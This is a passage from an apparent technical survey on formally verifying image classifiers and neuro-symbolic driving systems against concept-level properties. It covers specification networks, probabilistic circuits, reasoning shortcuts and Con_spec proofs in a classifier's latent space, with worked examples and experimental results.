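The obvious objection is that $g$ makes mistakes, so the proof is about what $g$ classifies as stop signs, not actual stop signs. The two kinds of mistake have different effects.

Suppose $g$ misses a real sign. The rule then requires nothing of $f$, and the car may drive on. However, the damage has a limit. If a verifier has proved the rule for all the scenes in question, $f$ brakes whenever $g$ fires, so

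$$P(f \text{ brakes} \mid \text{stop sign}) \;\ge\; P(g \text{ fires} \mid \text{stop sign}).$$

If $g$ detects 99% of real stop signs, the tested network $f$ brakes for at least 99% of them, because it can fail to brake only for signs that $g$ misses.

If $g$ instead raises a false alarm by firing at a red balloon, the rule requires the car to brake, and a network that correctly keeps driving fails verification. If a developer then retrains $f$ until it passes, $f$ will have learned to brake for balloons, which is dangerous if another car is close behind.

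Xie and colleagues propose making the two networks as independent as possible. They consider it crucial to train $g$ on a different dataset, and recommend a different architecture and training settings. They also suggest that researchers could share specification networks in public repositories, and that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks.

Independence helps in the search for errors. If both networks learned from the same photographs and both miss signs with graffiti, those signs produce no counterexample. A specification network trained on different data may detect some of them and reveal the error in $f$. But once the proof succeeds, independence adds nothing to the guarantee, because the inequality above holds however the two networks were trained. Independence also makes the proof harder, since networks with less in common disagree on more inputs.

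Using $g$ as a specification is mainly useful if one $g$ serves many products. To know that $g$ detects 99% of stop signs, someone must test it on labelled pictures, and the same pictures could test $f$ directly. But a regulator could test a single $g$ extensively, and each manufacturer would then prove its own network against it. This makes the regulator the most convincing of the suggested suppliers of $g$. However, the manufacturer would need $g$'s weights to run the proof, and could use them to train a network that copies $g$, including its mistakes.

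### From a written sentence to a query about one image

The *Talking with Verifiers* pipeline of March 2026 also relies on other networks, a language model and an object detector, but uses them only to write the query about a given image $x$. For "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", Elboher and colleagues define the query as

$$\text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{B}(x, \text{coords}): \quad N(x') = N(x),$$

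where $N$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{B}(x, \text{coords})$ contains all the versions of $x$ with the detected region masked.

The detector runs before the verifier starts, so the verifier analyses only one network. This takes much less computation than a joint query, and any standard tool can do it. However, the proof takes the detector's output as a fixed list of coordinates, even if the detector has made a mistake. If it wrongly draws the box around the bird's foot, the proof is valid but concerns the foot rather than the intended concept. Elboher and colleagues write that users can apply verification tools in this way "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". That is correct for the final step, but the translation from sentence to query has no such guarantee. The pipeline therefore requires human approval and returns "unknown" without it.

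Each guarantee is still local to one image, as Elboher and colleagues acknowledge, because the pipeline needs a concrete sample to give the words a numerical meaning. Proofs for 1,000 bird photographs therefore don't cover a new one.

The restriction is easy to overlook because the sentences sound general. To check "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50," an example for a credit-scoring model, the pipeline takes one applicant, varies the age up to 50, and tests whether the decision stays the same. A reader would take the sentence as a claim about all young applicants. Age is a single input number, so an engineer could write the general version by letting the other inputs range over intervals too, though the proof would be harder. This isn't possible for beaks, because their pixels change from photograph to photograph.

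The formula also loses part of the sentence's meaning. The sentence about the bird requires the classification to be correct, but the formula only requires it to stay the same. The classifier in the experiments, a standard image network called ResNet-18, was right on about 75% of the bird photographs. On the rest, a successful proof would show that the classifier gives the same wrong answer when the beak is removed. The image parser must also fit each request into one of nine operations, such as removing an object, adding noise, changing the brightness or rotating. A user who asks about a beak hidden behind a leaf will get the nearest available operation.

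The practical use is therefore debugging. Someone who knows about birds but not verification can ask whether a classifier depends on the beak in a particular photograph, check by eye that the box surrounds the beak, and get a rigorous answer about the pixel values inside it.

### Programs that reason over probabilities

Some systems, called neuro-symbolic, keep the logic in the final product. For example, a network turns a camera image into probabilities for symbols such as "pedestrian" and "in lane", and a logical program combines these to reach a decision. Verifying such a system means tracking how a change in the image affects the network's probabilities and then the program's decision.

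Suppose the program brakes when the probability of "a pedestrian is present and in the lane" exceeds 0.7. For every image within $\varepsilon$ of a given one, a verifier has established that P(pedestrian) lies in $[0.90, 0.97]$ and P(in lane) in $[0.80, 0.95]$. If the two are independent, the program multiplies them. The product grows with each factor, so its bounds are

$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.97 \times 0.95 = 0.9215.$$

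Since 0.72 is above 0.7, the program brakes for every image in the neighbourhood.

Without independence, the probability of both could be as low as $0.90 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.70$, which does not exceed the threshold. A program that multiplies would still brake, because it computes the product whether or not independence holds. So the proof about braking is still valid, but 0.72 is no longer a valid lower bound on the probability that a pedestrian is in the lane.

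For a longer rule, the program multiplies the probabilities within each combination of true and false symbols that satisfies the rule, then adds up the results. With $n$ symbols there can be $2^n$ combinations. To avoid listing them for every image, engineers compile the rule once into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, use two traffic rules as their example. If there is a red light or a car in front, the vehicle must brake, and it must always either brake or accelerate but never both. Write $r$ and $c$ for the probabilities of a red light and a car in front, and $b$ and $a$ for those of braking and accelerating. The circuit computes the probability that the vehicle obeys the rules as

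$$p = b + a\,(1-r)(1-c).$$

The vehicle obeys if it brakes, or if it accelerates and the road is clear. With $b = 0.7$, $a = 0.3$, $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, the result is 0.724.

### Bounds through both parts

Such a circuit uses only operations that neural network verifiers already support, so Manginas and colleagues attach it to the network's output and export the whole system as a single file. The verifier handles this system as a network with a few unusual last layers. They then propagate intervals from the pixels to the final probability.

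Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds can be too wide. For the rule "either there is a pedestrian and the car brakes, or there is no pedestrian and the car keeps its lane", suppose the pedestrian's probability $q$ lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and the other two probabilities are exactly 0.9. The true result is $0.9q + 0.9(1-q) = 0.9$ for any $q$. Interval arithmetic bounds each term by $[0.36, 0.54]$ and returns $[0.72, 1.08]$, which includes values above 1, because it treats $q$ and $1-q$ as if both could be 0.6. In the example with the pedestrian in the lane, each symbol occurs only once, so multiplying the two intervals does not widen the bounds. The input intervals may still be too wide, because the image with the lowest pedestrian score need not be the one with the lowest lane score.

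Exact bounds can be computed in principle. The circuit's formula is linear in each symbol separately, so its minimum and maximum occur when every symbol is at an endpoint of its interval. But $n$ symbols have $2^n$ combinations of endpoints, and finding the one that gives the minimum or maximum is NP-hard even after compilation.

To measure the trade-off, Manginas and colleagues used a standard exercise in which a network recognises several handwritten digits and a program adds them up. The network stays the same while the logic grows quickly. Two digits can add up to 17 in only two ways, but five digits can do so in 4,335. The researchers compared interval propagation through the whole system with a hybrid that uses intervals for the network and an optimisation solver for exact bounds through the circuit. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the average bounds on the probability of the correct sum were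 close:

| Digits | Intervals throughout | Exact bounds for the circuit | Proved robust, intervals | Proved robust, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

With five digits, the interval method's range is about 23% wider on average, and it proves 1.6 percentage points fewer cases. But it is much faster, and Manginas and colleagues describe it as scaling exponentially better than the hybrid. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hybrid finished no case with five or six digits in 72 hours, although its solver could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method ran on one. Marabou, the solver behind NESAL's prototype, could not handle the complete system. On the digit network alone, it averaged 314 seconds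 per image, several orders of magnitude longer than the interval method needed for the network and the program together.

The second task applied the two traffic rules to 3,143 frames of dashcam video. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars in front with 97.2% accuracy. Another chose whether to stop or move forward and was right in 96.3% of cases. Manginas and colleagues counted a frame as robust if the probability of obeying the rules stayed above 0.5 throughout its neighbourhood:

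| $\varepsilon$ | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames proved robust | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0% |

Each proof took about 0.09 seconds on colour images of 240 by 320 pixels. NESAL's experiments used images with at most 784 pixels, so this is a large step towards realistic inputs.

The neighbourhoods are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is about 0.004. Even the largest $\varepsilon$ in the table is a quarter of that, so the neighbourhood contains no other image that such a camera could record. At that size the method proved nothing. The networks may still behave correctly there, but the bounds may be too loose to prove it. Almost all of the looseness comes from the two networks, since the circuit is small, and exact bounds for the circuit gave nearly identical results.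 Manginas and colleagues expect improvement from tighter bounding methods and from training that makes networks easier to verify.

NESAL also uses this test structure. One network detects red lights, another drives, and the rule compares their outputs. If both networks miss a red light and the second accelerates, the system counts as obeying the rule.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Manginas and colleagues trained their object detector on frames labeled for red lights and cars, which is direct evidence that its outputs match their names. Many neuro-symbolic systems have no such labels, because annotating every concept is expensive. Engineers write the rules by hand and train the network only on the final decision, hoping that it will also learn the right concepts, but it may not. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut as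 a case where the system's decisions are accurate and comply with the rules but its concepts are wrong.

Suppose the training data for an addition task consist of two examples, a picture of 4 and 5 with the label 9, and a picture of 3 and 2 with the label 5. The network must assign a digit to each of the four shapes. Any assignment fits the data if the first two digits add up to 9 and the other two to 5. There are ten ways to do the first and six to do the second, so 60 assignments fit perfectly, but only one is intended. More examples can help. Adding a picture of two 4s with the label 8 leaves only the correct digits for the shapes 4 and 5.

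In the driving task, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian still makes the right decision in every possible case, so even unlimited examples of the same kind can't rule out the swap. Different combinations of symbols can also lead to the same answer in the addition task, but there a shape must stand for the same digit in every sum, so further sums can rule out wrong assignments. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The driving rule has such a symmetry because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged.

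The shortcut does not harm the decisions as long as the rules stay the same, but it becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols with different rules. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. With the swapped symbols, it would drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

Verification is another form of reuse, and Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong concepts change the meaning of the verified property. How much this matters depends on the property. If a network swaps the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", a proof that the car stops for "pedestrian or red light" is still correct for real pedestrians and real lights, but a proof that the ambulance never passes a "pedestrian" becomes a proof about traffic lights. Robustness proofs don't rule out this error, since a network can confuse the two symbols stably.

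*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes the swap from another kind of shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rules trivially, without learning the concepts at all. For example, if the "pedestrian" symbol never fires and "red light" fires for both pedestrians and red lights, the rule "if pedestrian, then stop" holds vacuously, as with the traffic-sign proofs in NESAL's experiments.

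Nobody knows how common reasoning shortcuts are in deployed systems, though Marconato and colleagues list many benchmarks where standard training produces them. Accuracy on the final decision can't reveal them. The direct remedy is to label concepts, and a few labels may help considerably. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) trained networks to satisfy the rules while also comparing each input with a handful of labelled examples. The networks learned the right concepts significantly more often, including on a real driving dataset. For a verifier, the most useful labels are on scenes that contain one of the confused concepts without the other, such as a pedestrian crossing at a green light.

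## Proving concept properties in the latent space with linear constraints

A specification network gives the verifier a second network to analyse. At the 7th Symposium on AI Verification in 2024, Mangal and colleagues presented a way to avoid most of this extra work by reading the concepts from the latent vector that the tested network already computes. Their language, Con_spec, is the most direct attempt so far to prove properties about named concepts in an image classifier of realistic size. A solver needs only a few seconds per property because it analyses just the network's last layer. The method's main weakness is that it leaves out the earlier layers, where many of the network's mistakes happen.

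### What a Con_spec property looks like

A property combines two kinds of basic statement about an image $x$. The strength predicate ${>}(x, con_1, con_2)$ is true when the concept representation map gives $con_1$ a higher score than $con_2$. The statement $\text{predict}(x, c)$ is true when class $c$ alone has the network's highest score. The whole grammar fits on one line:

$$E ::= {>}(x, con_1, con_2) \;\mid\; \text{predict}(x, c) \;\mid\; \neg E \;\mid\; E \wedge E \;\mid\; E \vee E$$

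An implication $A \Rightarrow B$ is short for $\neg A \vee B$. Since $x$ is the same image throughout a formula, Mangal and colleagues usually leave it out and write "wheels > ears".

They define the presence of a concept as a series of comparisons:

$$\text{hasCon}(x, con) := \bigwedge_{con_i \ne con} {>}(x, con, con_i).$$

A developer can then require that an image with metallic and wheels but without ears receives the label "truck" or "car":

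$$\text{hasCon}(\text{metallic}) \wedge \text{hasCon}(\text{wheels}) \wedge \neg\text{hasCon}(\text{ears}) \Rightarrow \text{predict}(\text{truck}) \vee \text{predict}(\text{car}).$$

The negation in this formula is weaker than it looks, because "not hasCon(ears)" is true whenever any concept on the list outscores ears. If the list includes "hairy", a photograph of a very hairy dog can count as having no ears.

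The experiments mostly use properties that run in the other direction, such as

$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

Mangal and colleagues call these formal explanations, because they test whether the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons. A proof shows only that wheels outscore ears whenever the network predicts "truck". The network may still have based its prediction on something else that trucks have in common.

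### Translating one latent space into another

Mangal and colleagues compute each concept direction by averaging the vectors of captions built from about 70 templates, such as "a blurry photo of the …" and "a photo containing a … object". *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence against putting several concepts into one caption, such as "wheels and metallic". In its image searches with CLIP's text vectors, captions that combined several conditions worked less well than separate ones, because CLIP weighted the words unevenly and often failed to account for negations.

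These directions lie in CLIP's latent space, but the network under test has a latent space of its own. Let $w = f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ be the tested network's latent vector and $g(x)$ the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces for the same image. Following Moayeri and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues connect the two spaces with an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix $M$ and adds a vector $d$. They choose $M$ and $d$ to minimise the average squared error over $n$ training images:

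$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \big\| M f_{\text{enc}}(x) + d - g(x) \big\|^2.$$

The score of a concept with direction $u$ is then $\cos(Mw + d,\, u)$. CLIP's image encoder is needed only to fit the map, so the proof does not use it.

A more flexible map would fit better, but a deep network could learn to detect wheels by itself from the tested network's representations, and the scores would then provide little information about the tested network. Moayeri and colleagues therefore chose affine maps to limit how much the map can change the meaning of its input.

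They found that such maps work surprisingly well across different architectures and training methods. In one test, they mapped the vectors of vision models trained on unlabelled images into CLIP's space. By comparing these vectors with CLIP's text vectors for 17 broad categories, they could classify images with 85% accuracy. The maps worked less well when the source model's vectors had fewer dimensions than the target's.

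### Why checking the head is enough

Mangal and colleagues' main theorem concerns any network that one can split into an encoder and a head:

$$(f, rep, B) \models e \quad \text{exactly when} \quad (f_{\text{head}}, \widehat{rep}, f_{\text{enc}}(B)) \models e.$$

Here $\widehat{rep}$ is the same concept map applied directly to latent vectors, and $f_{\text{enc}}(B)$ is the set of latent vectors that the encoder produces from the inputs in $B$.

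The head receives only $w$, so the prediction depends on the image only through $w$, as do the concept scores. Each basic statement therefore has the same truth value for the image $x$ as for its latent vector, and joining statements with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this. Checking every image in $B$ is thus equivalent to checking every vector in $f_{\text{enc}}(B)$.

Verifying only the head reduces the number of parameters to analyze from about 11 million to 5,130 for ResNet18, the classifier in the experiments. The head is a single linear layer that turns 512 numbers into 10 class scores. But nobody can write down $f_{\text{enc}}(B)$ exactly for an interesting set of images, so in practice the verifier receives a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 coordinates. A successful proof covers every image whose latent vector falls inside the box, though a counterexample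 may be a vector that no real image produces.

The theorem holds for any predicate computable from $w$, including a linear probe, so it doesn't depend on CLIP or cosine similarity.

### From cosines to a linear program

Let $u$ and $v$ be the CLIP vectors for wheels and ears, and let $z = Mw + d$. Both cosines in "wheels > ears" divide by $\|z\|$, which is not linear in $w$, but it cancels just as it did for CLIP's own vectors, leaving

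$$(Mw + d) \cdot \left( \frac{u}{\|u\|} - \frac{v}{\|v\|} \right) > 0.$$

Everything except $w$ is a fixed number, so this is a linear inequality. A threshold such as $\cos(z, u) > 0.4$ would not simplify this way, because $\|z\|$ would appear on only one side. Comparing two concepts therefore makes the proof easier and avoids having to choose a threshold.

The prediction is linear too. If the head computes the scores $Aw + b$, the network prefers class $c$ to class $k$ when $(A_c - A_k) \cdot w + b_c - b_k \ge 0$, where $A_c$ is the row of $A$ for class $c$. To check "truck implies wheels > ears" on a box with limits $l_i$ and $h_i$, the solver looks for the worst violation:

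$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \varepsilon = (Mw + d) \cdot \left( \frac{v}{\|v\|} - \frac{u}{\|u\|} \right) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & l_i \le w_i \le h_i \quad \text{for every coordinate } i, \\
& (A_c - A_k) \cdot w + b_c - b_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k.
\end{aligned}$$

(This $\varepsilon$ measures the size of a violation and is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of pointwise robustness.) If the maximum is negative, the property holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the solver returns a vector that the head classifies as a truck but that scores at least as high on ears as on wheels.

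Maximising a linear quantity under linear inequalities is linear programming, one of the easiest problems in optimisation, and 512 unknowns is a small instance. There are no ReLUs, so the solver doesn't need to split the problem into cases. A head with several layers would reintroduce ReLUs, and the number of cases would grow exponentially, as it does for other verifiers.

### A two-dimensional example

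Suppose latent vectors have only two coordinates, $(w_1, w_2)$, and the network predicts "truck" when $w_1 \ge w_2$. Let wheels be $(1, 0)$ and ears $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1, and let the map leave every vector unchanged. Apart from the shared factor $\|w\|$, the wheels score is $w_1$ and the ears score is $0.6 w_1 + 0.8 w_2$. The violation is

$$\varepsilon = (0.6 w_1 + 0.8 w_2) - w_1 = 0.8 w_2 - 0.4 w_1,$$

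so wheels outscore ears exactly when $w_1 > 2 w_2$. The head is less demanding, since it predicts "truck" whenever $w_1 \ge w_2$. Any vector between these two lines, such as $(1, 0.75)$, is a truck with more ears than wheels.

In the box where both coordinates run from 0 to 1, the vectors that the network classifies as trucks form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Because $\varepsilon$ is linear, it reaches its maximum over this triangle at a corner. Its values at the three corners are $0$, $-0.4$ and $0.4$, so the property fails, and the worst violation is $0.4$ at $(1,1)$.

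Now restrict the box to $w_1$ in $[0.8, 1]$ and $w_2$ in $[0, 0.3]$. The worst point combines the smallest $w_1$ with the largest $w_2$ and gives

$$\varepsilon = 0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.08.$$

The maximum is negative, so the property holds for all infinitely many vectors in this box. The network and concepts are the same as before, and only the input scope has changed.

The example also shows that a larger $\varepsilon$ can reflect a longer vector rather than a more serious confusion of concepts. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ point in the same direction, so for both, the cosine similarity with ears exceeds that with wheels by about 0.28. But $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second, because cancelling the norm multiplies the difference by the vector's length.

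### Why wide boxes fail

In 512 dimensions there is far more room for counterexamples. The choice between ten classes depends only on the nine differences between the truck score and the other scores, so a latent vector can move in at least 503 independent directions without changing these differences. A concept comparison depends on its own direction, and unless that direction lies within the nine dimensions that the head uses, one can reduce the lead of wheels over ears without changing the prediction. A box that is wide enough in every direction will then contain a counterexample, however well the network was trained.

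A box's shape makes this worse, because the solver can set all the coordinates to their least favourable values at once. If each coordinate can reduce the lead by only 0.01, all 512 together can reduce it by 5.12. A violation on a wide box is therefore weak evidence against the network, and it is more useful to measure how large a box can be before the proof fails.

### The case study on RIVAL10

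Mangal and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. Its creators annotated each photograph with attributes, 18 of which serve as concepts here. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly, and CLIP, using captions for the ten classes, reached 98.79%. On the test images, the affine map between the two models accounted for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors ($R^2 = 0.786$).

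The properties also came from the annotations. A concept counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Each relevant concept should outscore each irrelevant one, which gives 72 strength predicates for trucks and 522 across all ten classes.

Mangal and colleagues first measured how often the predicates were true on test images of the right class. For trucks and cars the rates were mostly high, with the concept "text" as the main exception. They then tried to prove only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images. In the experiment on CLIP, this left 32 of the 45 predicates for cars but only 37 of the 72 for trucks, even though all the truck predicates sound obvious to a person.

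The boxes for ResNet18 were built in three ways. Each used the smallest and largest values of each coordinate over some group of images as the box's limits.

| Region | Images that set the limits | Result for trucks and cars |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | All images that the network assigns to the class | Violations, the largest of the three |
| $A_2$ | Only those that it assigns correctly | Smaller violations on every property |
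| $A_3$ | Groups that share a pattern of neuron activity (11 boxes for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller still overall, with different properties holding in different boxes |

The properties varied considerably. In the truck boxes, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large violation.

Mangal and colleagues expected smaller violations in $A_2$ than in $A_1$ because they thought the network should satisfy more properties when its answer is right. A simpler explanation is that the $A_2$ box lies inside the $A_1$ box, since the correctly classified images are a subset of all the images assigned to the class. The worst violation in a box can't exceed the worst in a larger box that contains it, so removing images at random would produce the same ordering. Showing that correctness matters would require comparing $A_2$ with boxes built from random groups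 of the same number of images.

Three of the $A_3$ boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had no violations. Each had been built from a single image, so its lower and upper limits were equal and the box was a single point. Checking such a box is the same as running the network on that image. The other $A_3$ boxes contained infinitely many vectors, so when the solver proved that a property held throughout one of them, it established something that testing individual vectors couldn't.

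Mangal and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP itself, which needs no affine map. For each class, they took the average image vector and let every coordinate vary by up to $\gamma$ standard deviations in either direction. The solver found a counterexample in every case, even at $\gamma = 0.25$. The typical violation grew from about 0.3 at $\gamma = 0.25$ to about 6 at $\gamma = 2$.

These two figures give a rough estimate of where proofs would begin to succeed. The maximum of the linear program is a concave function of $\gamma$, and it rises by about 3.3 per standard deviation between $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 2$. Below 0.25 it must therefore change at least that quickly, so it reaches zero at a $\gamma$ of 0.16 or more. A typical property should then be provable in a box that extends 0.15 standard deviations around the average, though few if any real images may have vectors that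 close to the average in all 512 coordinates.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large models but that the properties hold only in small regions, which they compare to local robustness. They attribute many of the violations to meaningless vectors in the boxes. The comparison with local robustness is fair in terms of size, but most of the $A_3$ boxes contain the vectors of several different photographs, whereas a robustness proof covers tiny changes to just one.

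### No objects, only images

First-order languages usually have variables for objects and statements about how those objects are related. In Con_spec, which is described as a first-order language, the variable $x$ stands for a whole image, and both basic statements apply to that image. "Wheels > ears" compares two scores and doesn't relate any wheels to any ears. For a photograph of a dog on the back of a truck, the predicate can't express that the ears belong to the dog. Con_spec also can't express $\text{inFront}(p, v)$ for a particular pedestrian $p$ and a particular van $v$.

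One could add a relation to the language without invalidating the theorem, as long as the relation can be computed from $w$. With a linear probe for "a pedestrian is in front of a van", the check would remain a linear program. But the latent vector would have to contain that information. ResNet18's encoder ends with average pooling, which replaces each feature's values across the image with their average. Swapping the positions of two sets of features just before this step doesn't change $w$, so $w$ contains spatial relations only if earlier layers encode them in the features. CLIP's vectors may not represent relations well either.

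Comparisons can also be true when neither concept is present. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) examined the same ResNet18, CLIP model and kind of map, and found that "tail > beak" was true for a large share of the correctly classified trucks. They suggest that other things in the pictures, or dependencies between concepts, may cause this. Whatever the cause, a proof of "truck implies tail > beak" would not be evidence that trucks have tails.

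### When the map and CLIP disagree

Mangal and colleagues call an alignment faithful if the map reproduces CLIP's vector for every image, which their affine map did not do. CLIP correctly classifies one test photograph of a plane when given the image directly, but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. When the researchers passed ResNet18's latent vector through the affine map and applied CLIP's classifier to the result, the label was also "ship". The same procedure labeled a photograph of a ship as a frog.

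In such a case, the map may have lost information that ResNet18 had, or ResNet18's encoder may never have represented the plane correctly. In 2024, the researchers presented these photographs as evidence that the alignment was not faithful. A year later, Hu and colleagues, who include most of the same people, assumed that the map is of high quality and adopted the second explanation. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For 61 of these 145, the mapped vector led CLIP's classifier to a wrong answer, and Hu and colleagues counted them as encoder errors. For the other 84, the mapped vector still led to the right answer, so they attributed the errors to ResNet18's head.

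To test this diagnosis, they damaged the network by randomising a few neurons. After damage to the encoder, the method reported 4,271 encoder errors and 405 head errors. After damage to the head, it reported 101 encoder errors and 4,571 head errors. This is good evidence that the map carries information about where a mistake arises, at least for crude damage.

If the second explanation is often right, a faithful map isn't always desirable. Suppose the encoder represents a ship as something frog-like. A map that still produced CLIP's vector for a ship would hide the error. A formal explanation is about what the network has represented, so the concept scores should reflect that representation even when it is wrong.

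The consequence is worse for a safety rule such as "if the image has a pedestrian, the network outputs brake". If the encoder represents a pedestrian as empty road, the concept score does not register the pedestrian either, because it is computed from the same latent vector as the prediction. The rule is then vacuously true. Xie and colleagues recommended making the specification network as independent as possible from the tested network, but in Con_spec the two share the entire encoder, which is why the proof takes little compute.

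Encoder errors, which a proof about the head does not prevent, are common in at least one setting. Hu and colleagues changed every test image slightly, by at most 8/255 per pixel, to fool the network. ResNet18 misclassified all of the altered images, and 93.27% of these errors were encoder errors by their method.

### Can statistics vouch for the map?

Mangal and colleagues respond to the problem of faithfulness by arguing that any concept map, even one that uses CLIP directly, needs statistical validation against human judgement. They therefore see no need to show that the mapped scores equal CLIP's. One can test the mapped scores against human judgement and use them if they pass. Mangal and colleagues would also exclude any concept that CLIP represents poorly.

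This is a reasonable answer to the narrow objection, since agreement with CLIP was only a means of getting meaningful scores. But their test of the scores is not very demanding. It checks whether wheels score higher than ears on images of trucks. A map that detected only whole trucks, and gave high scores to all the typical truck concepts whenever one was present, would pass perfectly without detecting wheels. Testing whether a map detects the wheels themselves would require comparing its scores on trucks with visible wheels and trucks with hidden wheels. RIVAL10's annotations allow this comparison because they describe individual images.

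Moayeri and colleagues did use the image-level annotations, with a larger network, ResNet-50, and 28 attributes. They report an AUROC of 0.8, with 28% of the attributes below 0.75. The scores are clearly informative, but an AUROC of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen image without an attribute still scores higher than a randomly chosen image with it about 20% of the time. The scores may also partly reflect the class of the image rather than the attribute itself, since most images with wheels are vehicles.

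Even a perfect test would cover only the kinds of images in the test set. The linear program searches the corners of a box, where the map is least trustworthy because those combinations of coordinate values may never have appeared in its training data. This undermines counterexamples more than proofs, because a proof over a box that contains the test images' vectors also covers those images, and for them its conclusion is as reliable as the concept scores.

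### From proof to testing

Since 2024, several of Con_spec's creators have used the same ideas for purposes that don't require a proof. Hu and colleagues count how often each strength predicate holds and use the resulting "semantic heatmaps" to find faults and flag suspicious inputs. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose using vision-language models to debug, test and monitor perception systems, though they acknowledge that these models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. Other researchers search for violations of concept-based properties, as in *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025). Elboher and colleagues still use formal proof but return to pixel regions in individual images.

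*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these projects, returns to relations. It tests driving networks against requirements such as not accelerating when another vehicle is at most 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It starts with real photographs on which the network obeys the rule, uses a generative model to edit something that should make no difference, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and checks whether the network still obeys. Changing the colour to blue, green or teal consistently produced failures. Among changes to the vehicle's type, turning it into a truck produced the most failures.

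The relations "in front" and "in the same lane" already hold in the original photograph, and Mozumder and colleagues assume that the edit preserves them, so they don't have to find either relation in a latent space. They can therefore test a rule that Con_spec can't express. Their search returns images on which the network fails, but if it finds none, the rule may still be false for other images.

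## Which inputs a proof covers

To prove a rule that Mozumder and colleagues could only test, a verifier needs a mathematical description of the images the proof covers. Nobody can write one for the pictures that a camera on a road could record, and the set of all possible pictures is far too large. At 80 by 64 greyscale pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are about $10^{12330}$ of them.

A scope can therefore be too wide or too narrow, and many are both. If it is too wide, the verifier may return counterexamples that no camera will ever record, while a scope that is too narrow leaves out scenes that the car will encounter, so the proof doesn't cover them.

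### Proofs over a latent region

Suppose a verifier has proved a property $Q$ for every vector in a region $R$ of the latent space. Any input $x$ whose latent vector $f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ lies in $R$ then has the property too:

$$\text{for all } z \in R:\ Q(z) \quad\text{implies}\quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } f_{\text{enc}}(x) \in R:\ Q(f_{\text{enc}}(x)).$$

The covered set can be large and can include photographs that differ in nearly every pixel. Running the encoder on a photograph and checking whether the output is in $R$ shows whether the set includes it. But the set also includes any image of static, and any photograph that the encoder misrepresents, if the encoder's output for it is in $R$. The proof gives no information about images whose outputs are outside $R$.

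A counterexample in $R$ is harder to interpret, because it is a fault of the network only if some input produces that vector. Consider a toy encoder that turns one number into two:

$$f_{\text{enc}}(x) = \big(\max(0, x),\ \max(0, -x)\big).$$

The input $0.7$ gives $(0.7, 0)$ and $-0.7$ gives $(0, 0.7)$. No input makes both coordinates positive. A developer who has observed the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, from the inputs $1$ and $-1$, might draw the smallest box around them, in which both coordinates run from 0 to 1. The property $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ holds for every input between $-1$ and $1$, since the sum is $|x|$. But a verifier searching this box returns the counterexample $(1, 1)$, which no input produces. The box also misses the input $1.5$, which gives $(1.5, 0)$ and violates the property.

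A tighter shape avoids the false alarm. Here, the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the observed vectors, is the line segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The property holds on the whole segment, so the proof succeeds. But the proof covers only the inputs $1$ and $-1$, which the developer had already seen.

In many dimensions, even a box can miss a lot. If a developer draws one around the latent vectors of $n$ photographs, a new photograph from the same source exceeds the observed range of any one coordinate with probability $2/(n+1)$, because its value is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values. With 1,000 photographs and 512 independent coordinates, the new one falls inside the box with probability

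$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{1001}\right)^{512} \approx 0.36.$$

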